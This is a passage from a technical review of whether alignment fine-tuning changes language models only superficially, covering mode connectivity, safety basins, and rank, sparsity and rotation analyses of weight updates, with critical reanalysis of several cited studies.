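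$$B = \max_{\alpha}\,\big[\,L(\theta(\alpha)) - (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta_0) - \alpha\,L(\theta_1)\,\big].$$

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) counts two models as having *linear mode connectivity* if $B$ is close to zero. A "mode" is a low-loss solution found by training.

Suppose the base model has a loss of 2 and the aligned model a loss of 3. Halfway along the line, the weighted average of the two losses is 2.5. If the actual loss there is 2.9, the barrier is at least 0.4. If the loss instead rises evenly from 2 to 3, the barrier is zero.

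Some papers subtract the plain mean of the losses at the two ends, wherever the highest point on the line lies. *BUMP* (2026) states in its definition that this version is for models with about equal losses. It would give the even rise from 2 to 3 a barrier of 0.5, just because one end is worse than the other. Base and aligned models rarely have equal losses on the same data, so the weighted version is the right one here.

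### Why models with a shared past connect

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced this test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) to find out how much the random order of the training data affects where a network ends up. They trained two copies of an image classifier on differently ordered data and measured the error along the line between them. When the copies split at the random starting weights, the models partway along the line did no better than guessing for every network except the smallest. When the copies shared the first part of training, the barrier, or rise in error along the line, fell below 2 percentage points, the threshold for counting them as connected. This shared part was 3% of training for a small network on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a larger one on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

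A barrier can separate two independently trained networks even if they compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its function, so averaging two such networks can mix neurons with unrelated roles. Rescaling the weights can also create a barrier. In the earlier two-weight model $f = uvx$, the weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both give $f = x$, but their midpoint (5.05, 5.05) gives about $25.5x$. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling can make the barrier between two solutions arbitrarily large.

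Models fine-tuned from one base mostly avoid this problem because they inherit the same arrangement of neurons and usually stay close to it. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically requires either a shared early stretch of training or rearranging one network's neurons to match the other's. For fine-tuned models, pretraining is the shared stretch. A lack of barriers between them is therefore normal and is not particular evidence of shallow training.

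### What a barrier can prove

If fine-tuning is exactly lazy, there can be no barrier. The linearised model is linear in the weights, so its scores for the possible next tokens, called *logits*, change at a constant rate along the line:

$$z(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,z(0) + \alpha\,z(1).$$

The standard loss for a correct token $y$ is the cross-entropy,

$$\ell(z) = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - z_y .$$

The first term is a convex function of the logits, which means that its value between two points never exceeds the weighted average of its values at those points. The second term is linear. It follows that

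$$\ell(z(\alpha)) \le (1-\alpha)\,\ell(z(0)) + \alpha\,\ell(z(1))$$

for every token, and averaging over a dataset gives $B = 0$. This holds for any dataset, including text the model never trained on. It also holds for the line between two models that were both fine-tuned lazily from the same base. A clear barrier on any dataset therefore rules out exact laziness, although it doesn't show that training created a new feature.

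Convexity applies to cross-entropy but not to accuracy, refusal rates or harm scores. In the earlier worked example, RLHF raised a model's refusal rate from 2% to 99.8% by adding 10 to the log-odds of refusing. If the logits change at a constant rate along the line, the midpoint model refuses 75% of the time. Its loss on the refusal is 0.29, well below the average of 1.96 for the two ends. But behaviour can still change suddenly along the line, even when training was perfectly lazy. A model that always picks the likelier option would switch from always answering to always refusing about 39% of the way along.

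The absence of a barrier proves much less. When the two-weight model starts at 0.1, its kernel grows a hundredfold in training. Yet its squared loss falls steadily along the line from its initial weights to its trained ones, and exceeds the weighted average by at most 7% of the starting loss. Large networks can behave similarly. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2022) cites a 2014 finding by Goodfellow and colleagues that a network's loss falls without significant peaks along this line. Training from random weights can build features, so an equally smooth loss between a base model and an aligned one can't show that alignment fine-tuning built none.

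A stricter test compares the outputs of a model with interpolated weights to interpolated outputs, which are identical if training is exactly lazy. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov came close to this test by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then adding varying amounts of the difference between the copies to the original model. Adding the difference in weights and adding the difference in logits gave almost identical curves for how positive the generated text was and how natural it read. They suggest that lazy training explains the match. This is better evidence of lazy training than the absence of a barrier, but the match is between two average scores for a simple change of tone, and different next-token probabilities could produce the same averages.

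### Do disconnected models work differently?

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) conjectured that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight line of low loss joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as swapped neurons. Two models are mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. For example, a new background should not affect a model that recognises objects by shape, but a model that relies on the background will fail. The team showed that the conjecture holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer and tested it on small image classifiers.

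The main experiments used CIFAR-10 images, some with an added small box whose position gave away the class. Networks pretrained on this mixture were then fine-tuned on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the pretrained one and still relied on the box when there was one. In a related test, a network fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes classified 76% of such images correctly, but only 24% of images with boxes in random positions. When the box stayed in place and a different image replaced the original, the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 83% of the time. With a large learning rate, fine-tuning produced a barrier and the network learned to ignore the box.

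This result supports the worry that fine-tuning can improve a model's behaviour on its training data while leaving an unwanted habit from pretraining in place. But the reverse of the conjecture doesn't hold, because linearly connected models can use different mechanisms, as Lubana and colleagues point out. The conjecture also concerns how models respond to changes in the input, and those responses can differ without any new features. For example, if a base model complies whether or not a request is dangerous and an aligned model refuses only the dangerous ones, the two are dissimilar by this definition, even if the aligned model only put an old "danger" feature to a new use.

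### Fine-tuned language models

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, ran early tests on T5, a language model from Google. Copies fine-tuned on the same task connected well, even when they saw the data in different orders or trained on separate halves of it. This suggests that the connection came from learning the same task rather than memorising the same examples. For copies trained with *adapters*, small extra modules inserted into a frozen model, much of the performance was lost along the straight line between them if the adapters had started from different random weights, but a curved path still joined them. Copies fine-tuned on different tasks were disconnected, but further pretraining brought their low-loss regions closer together.

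*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to RLHF. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already had SFT, they used LoRA to train separate copies on different rewards. For news summaries, one reward favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. Averaging the copies' weights gave models with higher rewards than linear interpolation between the copies' rewards would give. The averaged models did about as well as models trained on a mixture of the two rewards. The same approach worked for forum answers, film reviews and helpful conversation, including one test that averaged four copies.

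Rame and colleagues attribute this to the models starting from the same pretrained weights, which keeps their weights close together. The average reward is neither convex nor concave in the logits, so lazy training alone would not guarantee their result. The experiment began after SFT, so it does not show whether the SFT model is linearly connected to its base model.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between LoRA-trained specialist models grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the reference length. The paper calls this moderate and suggests that LoRA keeps the models in the pretrained model's *basin*, the region of low loss around it. But if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 0.35 would cut the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%, enough to rule out exact laziness.

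### From the base model to the aligned one

Two studies tested the line between base and aligned models. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) interpolated between the base version of Qwen3 4B and its post-trained versions. On the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text, the loss rose towards the post-trained end without a sharp barrier. This rise is expected because the Pile is closer to a base model's training data than to post-training data. They saw similar trends in the loss on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and in the accuracy of generated answers.

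Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested behaviour along the path between the base and aligned models in the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They mostly used a slightly curved path, but a straight one gave nearly the same results. The table shows the scores for Gemma 3 12B. Higher is better in every column. The first three score columns come from the straight path, and the toxicity scores appear to come from the curved one.

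| Share of aligned weights | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard mathematics (MATH) | Avoiding toxicity (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.0 | 46.4 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 75.1 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned model) | 39.8 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

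No score collapses along the line between the two models, and on general knowledge the mixtures with 30% to 70% aligned weights score higher than both the base and aligned models. Instruction following and mathematics improve fairly steadily as the aligned share grows. The toxicity score doesn't change over the first half of the path, and about two thirds of its improvement comes in the last tenth, or all of it in Qwen2.5 7B.

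Lazy training can produce a sudden jump, but it is hard to explain one this late with it. Suppose the aligned model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with 90% confidence, and the mixture with 90% aligned weights still gets it wrong. If the logits changed at a constant rate, the base model would have to give the right answer a probability of less than three in a billion. That is implausible, because Hu and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence roughly matches their accuracy. They also found that alignment raised average confidence on a hard science test from about 40% to over 90%. If the aligned models are as confident on the toxicity test, the late jump is evidence against lazy training, but Hu and colleagues did not report confidence on that test, so the argument is incomplete.

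Harmful behaviour does not always change so late. *Imprinting* (2026) trained one copy of a model on responses from a harm-avoiding teacher model and another on responses from a harm-accepting one. The harm rate rose gradually along the line from the first copy to the second, while a step in a random direction had no comparable effect. The two copies differed by less than two points in accuracy on a general-knowledge test. These results show that one direction in weight space can control how often a model behaves harmfully without much effect on its knowledge, but not how many features that direction involves.

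### Does DPO leave the basin?

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) report an apparent exception in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on the same worked mathematics solutions with six methods, including SFT, DPO, an offline form of the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and RIFT, a version of SFT that weights each solution by its reward. They found no barrier on the line from SFT to offline GRPO or the line from offline GRPO to RIFT, and concluded that these three models share a basin. But they reported a "sharp non-monotonic barrier" between RIFT and DPO.

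The published figures do not support that description. The loss is 2.25 at the RIFT end, and beyond the midpoint it rises from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64, the loss of the DPO model itself, so none of these figures is higher than the DPO end. If 3.82 is the loss at the midpoint and 7.06 the loss three quarters of the way along, the weighted averages of the two end losses at those points are 5.45 and 7.04. The loss exceeds the weighted average only at the second point, which gives a barrier of about 0.02. Using the plain mean of the two end losses instead would give a barrier of 3.2, but only because the DPO end has a high loss.

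Even that high loss is partly an artefact of how Nikolich and colleagues measured it. They used the probability the model gives to the bare final answer straight after the question. They acknowledge that the DPO model gives an immediate answer a low probability because it writes much longer solutions before answering. Despite its far worse loss, the DPO model solved 94.2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 87.6% for the SFT model.

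They also compared the models' internal activations, using an index (CKA) that is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs the same way. Between the SFT and RIFT models, the index stayed above 0.99 in every layer. Between the DPO model and two of the others, it started near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onwards. In a second model family, Llama 3.2 3B, it fell to about 0.62. These comparisons are only between fine-tuned models, so they don't show which one moved away from the starting model. It may not have been the DPO model, because that model trained with a tenth of the learning rate, its weight update was about a thirteenth the size of the SFT model's, and its GSM8K score was almost the same as the starting model's 94.0%.

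All six runs started from a model that had already undergone alignment fine-tuning, so they do not show how far DPO moves a model from its base. But if the similarity figures are right, two models can differ considerably internally with almost no barrier between them, which limits what the line test can show.

### Basins and cliffs

The line test covers only one direction in weight space. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explored the space around several aligned models by adding random changes of increasing size to their weights. Scores on knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety tests stayed almost constant up to a certain size of change and then collapsed. The region of stable scores was larger in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, this region was as large for safety as for general knowledge, but in a Mistral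 model it was much smaller for safety.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) had earlier described such a region for safety, which it called the "safety basin". It found the same shape with two ways of judging harmful answers and with a second set of harmful prompts. The flat floor depends on the kind of score, however. Chen, Wei and colleagues saw it mainly when they marked each generated answer right or wrong, while measures based on probabilities changed smoothly, so a flat score can hide a steady loss of confidence. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring doesn't fully explain the flatness, because inside the basin the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

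Some directions damage a model far more than random ones do. When Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for the worst direction, even the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability they measured. Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The direction from Qwen2.5 7B to its official long-context version did about as little damage as a random one. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples gave a direction that quickly destroyed safety but left the other abilities intact.

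Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe a "narrow safety basin" in Llama 2 7B. Moving the aligned model along the line joining it to its base largely preserved safety, while moving it in the direction of harmful fine-tuning quickly made it unsafe. They concluded that directions at right angles to the alignment direction are dangerous, and penalising those directions during fine-tuning did reduce harmful answers. But in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, including the random directions that the earlier basin studies found harmless. So that angle cannot be what makes harmful fine-tuning dangerous.

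A wide basin is weak evidence that safety is deeply built into a model, because the width mostly reflects the number of dimensions. A random change of length $R$ in $d$ dimensions moves the weights by only about $R/\sqrt d$ in any one chosen direction. For a model with 8 billion weights, $\sqrt d$ is about 90,000, so a random change has to be about 90,000 times as long as a targeted one to move the weights equally far in the direction that matters. Refusal could therefore survive large random changes and still fail after a tiny targeted one, whether it depended on a single weak connection or on many new features.

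A sharp drop in safety after a small change to the weights also doesn't show that safety is shallow. Changing the weights in the worst directions destroyed general knowledge as quickly as safety, and general knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, which isn't usually considered shallow.

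## Are the weight changes low-rank, and do they rescale old pathways or build new ones?

The line test treats the whole difference between a base model and its aligned version as one direction, but within each weight matrix that difference can span anywhere from one direction to thousands. Researchers have therefore examined how many directions the change to each matrix, called the *weight update*, spans and whether the base model already used those directions.

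### Singular values, rank and LoRA

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $h$ into an output vector $Wh$. Any matrix is a sum of simple pathways,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Pathway $i$ takes the part of the input that lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the *singular value* $\sigma_i$, and produces an output along the direction $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The *rank* of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix has full rank when its rank equals the smaller of its two dimensions.

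Rank gives a strong pathway and a barely detectable one the same weight. *Stable rank* takes strength into account:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a rank of 100 but a stable rank of only 1.99.

LoRA limits the rank of an update in advance. Developers freeze $W$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, whose product $BA$ is the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one update takes 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method cut GPT-3's trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. On GPT-3 and three smaller models, it performed as well as or better than full fine-tuning.

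There was already evidence that fine-tuning could make do with very few numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted the weights to

$$w = w_0 + P\theta,$$

where $w_0$ are the pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random projection and $\theta$ is a short list of trainable numbers. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is roughly the length $\theta$ needs for good performance. With just 200 numbers, a RoBERTa model reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension.

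These results suggest that fine-tuning needs to change the weights in only a few directions, but that does not imply that it adds no new features. If 200 numbers are enough, fine-tuning cannot be adding much information, which agrees with the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found. If fine-tuning is lazy, so few numbers can be enough because a random projection roughly preserves the kernel.

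### Low rank and shallowness are different things

Suppose a layer ignores some direction $v$ in its input, so that $Wv = 0$. Adding the rank-one update $u v^\top$ makes the layer produce an output along $u$ whenever its input has a component along $v$, so even an update of the lowest possible rank can make a layer respond to something it could not respond to before. The network that Boursier and Flammarion analysed learned a missing feature through such a rank-one update, by rotating one spare neuron and so changing a single row of the hidden weight matrix.

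Multiplying every weight in a full-rank matrix by 1.01 gives an update of $0.01\,W$, which also has full rank. Every pathway keeps its directions and becomes 1% stronger, so the layer doesn't respond to anything new.

We should also distinguish the number of directions a task needs from the number training uses when nothing restricts it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that these numbers differ greatly for safety training. They fine-tuned three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but lowered their scores in mathematics, science and programming. LoRA, which restricts the weight changes to low rank, made them about as safe and mostly preserved their reasoning.

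In the 14-billion-parameter model, rank-one updates to the *MLP* layers, which process each token separately, gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning. Updating one matrix in each of 16 middle layers, out of 48, did almost as well. Full fine-tuning of the same model produced updates with stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers, but the rank-one results show that learning to refuse did not require such high ranks.

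Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the damage to reasoning with a linear model. Let $r$ be the rank that LoRA allows, $r_{\text{new}}$ the rank that the new task needs, and $d_{\text{old}}$ the stable rank of the old task's solution. If $r$ is at least $r_{\text{new}}$, and under assumptions that include the two tasks using separate input directions, the loss on the old task is at most about

$$C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}},$$

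where $C$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With four more directions than the new task needs, the bound is 4% of $C$ if the old ability has a stable rank of 100, but 40% if it has a stable rank of 10. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task is simple and the old ability is complex. As this predicts, LoRA gave no good balance when they gave safety training to Qwen2 1.5B Instruct and tried to preserve its ability to follow instructions. That was one small model, however, and it differs from the reasoning models in many ways.

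This is good evidence that a change in very few directions can make a model refuse. But the models had already been fine-tuned, and the safety tests used plainly harmful requests with no attempts to trick the model. Such requests are the easy case, as they were for the output-layer correction that Chen and colleagues trained. We also can't tell from the rank what the one direction in each matrix responds to. It could be an existing feature for danger or a combination that the base model never used. Updates in successive layers can also build on one another, so a set of rank-one updates may compute something that none of them could compute alone.

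### Comparing updates with noise

Most aligned models come from unrestricted fine-tuning, and the rank of their updates depends heavily on the measure used. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared several measures on updates and on random matrices of the same shape. One measure counts the singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. By this count, the SFT update to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was at 97% of full rank, and the difference between two random sets of starting weights, which is pure noise, was at 99.6%. Stable rank gave a very different result from this count, which had at first led Altaf to conclude that fine-tuning looks almost like noise.

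In the table, the *energy* of a direction is its singular value squared, and the ranks are percentages of the maximum.

| Measure | What it counts | SFT update | Noise | Update below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% of the largest | 97.3 | 99.6 | 2% |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values | 81.6 | 92.8 | 12% |
| Energy rank | Directions needed to hold 90% of the energy | 54.1 | 71.6 | 24% |
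| Participation ratio | One over the sum of the squared energy shares | 38.1 | 75.4 | 49% |
| Stable rank | Total energy over the energy of the strongest direction | 9.7 | 43.6 | 78% |

The update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. All five measures describe the same matrices and differ in how much weight they give to the strongest directions. An update's strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, against 0.6% in noise, but the many weak directions together still hold most of it. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. Raising the threshold from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value widens the gap between the update and noise from 2% to 18%.

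To test whether a concentrated update is a sign of alignment, Altaf fine-tuned the same two base models on other kinds of text, with the same optimiser settings and number of tokens. The table gives the stable ranks, again as percentages of the maximum.

| Matrix | Qwen2.5 0.5B | SmolLM2 360M |
|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions (SFT) | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Update from Python code | 9.4 | 3.4 |
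| Update from Wikipedia with the words shuffled | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Pretrained weights | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Noise | 43.6 | 35.4 |

The SFT update does not stand out. The most concentrated update comes from training on shuffled text, which can teach a model little beyond how common each word is. Altaf has no explanation for this. A low stable rank therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to be an assistant.

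In the DPO test, Altaf trained one copy of the Qwen SFT model on 10,000 pairs of responses and another on the same pairs with the better and worse responses swapped in a random half of them, which leaves no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first copy favoured the better response 65% of the time and the second 51%. Yet the two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank (5.3% and 5.5%). Their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical, about the same as the 0.28 between two DPO runs on correctly labelled data. The first copy had learned some preferences, but these measurements did not reveal them in the weights. The preferences were fairly weak, though, and the test covered only one small model.

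The directions do depend somewhat on the training data. Two SFT runs on Qwen with different instruction samples overlapped by 0.32, while an SFT run and a Wikipedia run overlapped by 0.22. Random directions would overlap by 0.04.

Altaf's own training runs used models of only 0.36 and 0.5 billion parameters, but 13 pairs of released models, with up to 8 billion parameters, show the same mix of a few strong directions and a long tail. The stable ranks of their weight differences were 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. In another pair, the obvious base model for the released OLMo 2 1B SFT model turned out not to be its parent, and the two models' weights were unrelated. Their difference still had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% for the true SFT update, so a plausible spectrum doesn't show that one model was trained from the other.

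### An unchanged effective rank

In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of whole weight matrices, not of the updates, before and after post-training. They compared seven pairs of Llama and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The effective rank was about 85% of full rank and barely changed. In one matrix of Qwen3 14B, it was 935 both before and after. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the directions of the pretrained weights, retains the knowledge stored there and is therefore superficial.

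The inference doesn't follow, because effective rank depends only on the singular values. Multiplying $W$ by a rotation changes the directions of its outputs but leaves every singular value the same. Randomly rotating every matrix in a network would therefore make it produce nonsense without changing any of the effective ranks.

Altaf confirmed the problem using updates of realistic size. On all seven pairs in that test, post-training changed the effective rank of the weights by at most 0.5%, and so did a random update of the same size. In Qwen3 0.6B, random updates cut the base model's GSM8K score from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, even when one had exactly the same singular values as the real update and differed only in its directions. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13% and produced an instruct model that scored 64.5%. Effective rank can therefore stay nearly the same whether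 an update improves the model or ruins it. The real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random ones, so they have some structure, but that alone does not make them shallow.

Wu and colleagues also proposed an edit that keeps the strongest directions of each update and shrinks the rest, moving the instruct model slightly back towards its base. They reported average gains of 0.2 to 1.7 points across their benchmarks. In Altaf's tests on Qwen3 0.6B, the edit changed only 1.1% of the update's energy and had no measurable effect. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised the GSM8K score by 3.4 points but seemed to lower the score on a hard science test. Any benefit in these tests came from making the update smaller, not from choosing directions by effective rank.

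### Sparse changes and rounding

An update can also be small in that it changes few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO and similar preference-training methods. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT. They then repeated one run with DPO and one with another reinforcement learning method, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well on average as the models from the first runs and had nearly identical weights.

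The changes were spread over almost every layer and matrix, so preference training did not just edit a small circuit. They also had nearly full rank, between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, if only the 4,096 entries on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change, 99.98% of the entries stay the same, but the update has full rank. Conversely, a rank-one update can change every entry.

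The source of the data mattered more than the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct solutions left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left less than 8% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little change to learn from responses it already finds likely. This fits the earlier point that training moves the weights less when the outputs start close to their targets.

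Many of these weights may have appeared unchanged because of rounding. The models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than about 0.00003 can be rounded away. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. When Altaf first fine-tuned models with weights kept in bf16, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

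Rounding could help explain why different training runs change many of the same weights. Two DPO runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Because bf16 spaces small numbers more finely than large ones, rounding is less likely to erase a tiny update to a small weight, and both runs start with the same small weights.

The apparent full rank has a similar problem, because rounding errors add many weak directions. In OLMo 2 1B, DPO and the reinforcement learning that followed changed the weights by 0.4% and 0.3% of their size, compared with 9.8% for SFT. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO update, and 3% in the reinforcement learning update, were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The safest conclusion is that these stages change the weights much less than SFT does. A small change can still greatly affect behaviour,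 as it did when the ten steps of harmful fine-tuning removed a model's safety.

### Rescaling, remixing and routing

Counting directions doesn't show how an update relates to the pathways the base model already had. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured this by expressing each update in terms of those pathways. Let $U$ and $V$ contain the output and input directions of the base model's matrix, and let $\Delta W$ be the update. Then

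$$P = U^\top \Delta W\, V$$

gives the strength of the new connection from each old input direction to each old output direction. The update splits into three parts:

- *Rescaling* is the diagonal of $P$. It makes old pathways stronger or weaker.
- *Remixing* is the rest of $P$. It connects an old input direction to the output direction of a different pathway.
- *Routing* is whatever is left of the update. It involves inputs that the layer ignored or outputs that it never produced.

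For example, take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 & 0.3\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The base layer sends the first input to the first output and the second input to the second, and does not use the third. The 0.2 is rescaling, because it strengthens the first pathway. The 0.5 is remixing, because it also sends the first input to the second output. The 0.3 is routing, because the layer now uses the third input.

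Qi and colleagues applied this to 12 training pipelines for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after training was above 0.9999 in every case, even when the update was 29% of the size of the weights. This similarity depends mostly on the largest singular values, and Altaf's result on effective rank suggests that a random update might leave it high too. Qi and colleagues therefore separately added the parts of each update back to the starting model and measured the average score on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows six of their 28 tests.

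| Training | Before | After | Rescaling only | Remixing only | Routing only | Remixing and routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 31.3 | 49.2 | 6.4 | 31.3 | 18.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning SFT | 21.2 | 60.4 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 56.1 |
| The same model, later reinforcement learning | 60.4 | 71.7 | 58.6 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| MiMo 7B, reasoning SFT | 9.6 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 44.7 | 66.8 |
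| OLMo 2 7B, general SFT | 5.0 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO | 8.6 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 11.7 |

Training had raised the score by at least one point in 25 of the 28 tests. In 24 of those 25, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's when the rescaling part was dropped. The exception was the small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which lost 20.3 points. Without the rescaling, it kept revising its reasoning, writing "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46, and often failed to reach a conclusion.

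The 24-of-25 result is weaker than it appears. In seven of the 25 cases, training had raised the score by less than 4.3 points, so the starting model would have passed the same test. In all but two of the SFT and reinforcement learning updates tested, rescaling made up at most 1.1% of the update's energy, so removing it left the update almost unchanged.

Only the two SFT runs with substantial rescaling allow a meaningful comparison, and their results conflict. In Qwen3 8B, removing the rescaling lowered performance by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2. In the DeepSeek-R1 run, removing the rescaling lowered performance by 20.3 points, and removing a random part lowered it by 5.0. Both runs also rescaled their pathways far more than chance would. Rescaling made up 15% and 20% of the energy in their updates, compared with an average of less than 0.1%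 for a random update to a matrix at least 1,000 entries wide.

The split between remixing and routing is also hard to interpret because, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, it mostly reflects matrix shapes. Routing made up between 26% and 59% of the energy, but this doesn't necessarily indicate a large departure from the base model. A square matrix of full size leaves no room for routing, while a long, thin one leaves a lot. In each layer of OLMo 2 7B, four of the seven matrices are square and three measure 11,008 by 4,096. Pure noise in matrices of these shapes would give an average routing share of 27%, close to the measured share of about 26% for both SFT and DPO.

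After reinforcement learning, remixing or routing alone often recovered much of the gain. For SFT on Qwen3 8B, either part alone did worse than the base model, but together they recovered nearly all of the gain. The two parts therefore don't correspond to separate abilities. An excerpt from *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* places the useful part of reinforcement learning updates largely within the base model's old directions. This seems to conflict with the results on routing, but they could both be true if the same improvement is present in both parts.

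Qi and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning versions of Qwen3 14B trained on the same data, and found that the remixing parts of their updates were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98. They conclude that the data and the amount of training matter more than the algorithm, but this finding also needs checking. Both updates were about 8% of the size of the weights, whereas reinforcement learning changed the weights by less than 1% in all but one of their other pipelines. Altaf found that Qwen's own post-training changed Qwen3 8B by 8.4%. If Qi and colleagues measured both updates from the base model when training had started from a post-trained checkpoint, or the reverse, both updates would include the difference between those two checkpoints, which would make them look nearly identical.

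### Coordinated rotations

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, described the same kind of change as a rotation. They compared the singular values and directions of each matrix before and after post-training. All the main singular values had grown or shrunk by nearly the same factor $\alpha$, and the input and output directions had rotated together. If $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of the old singular values and $Q$ is the shared rotation, their approximation is

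$$W_{\text{after}} \approx (UQ)\,(\alpha\Sigma)\,(VQ)^\top .$$

They tested this on two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B. Replacing the instruct model's singular values with rescaled ones from its base barely changed its GSM8K score, from 85.1% to 85.6%, but lowered its scores on two harder tests by about four points each. Using singular values from a model with different pretraining data reduced every score to zero. Undoing the rotation on one side of the attention matrices also reduced every score to zero, but applying the other side's rotation in its place restored the GSM8K score to 84.5%.

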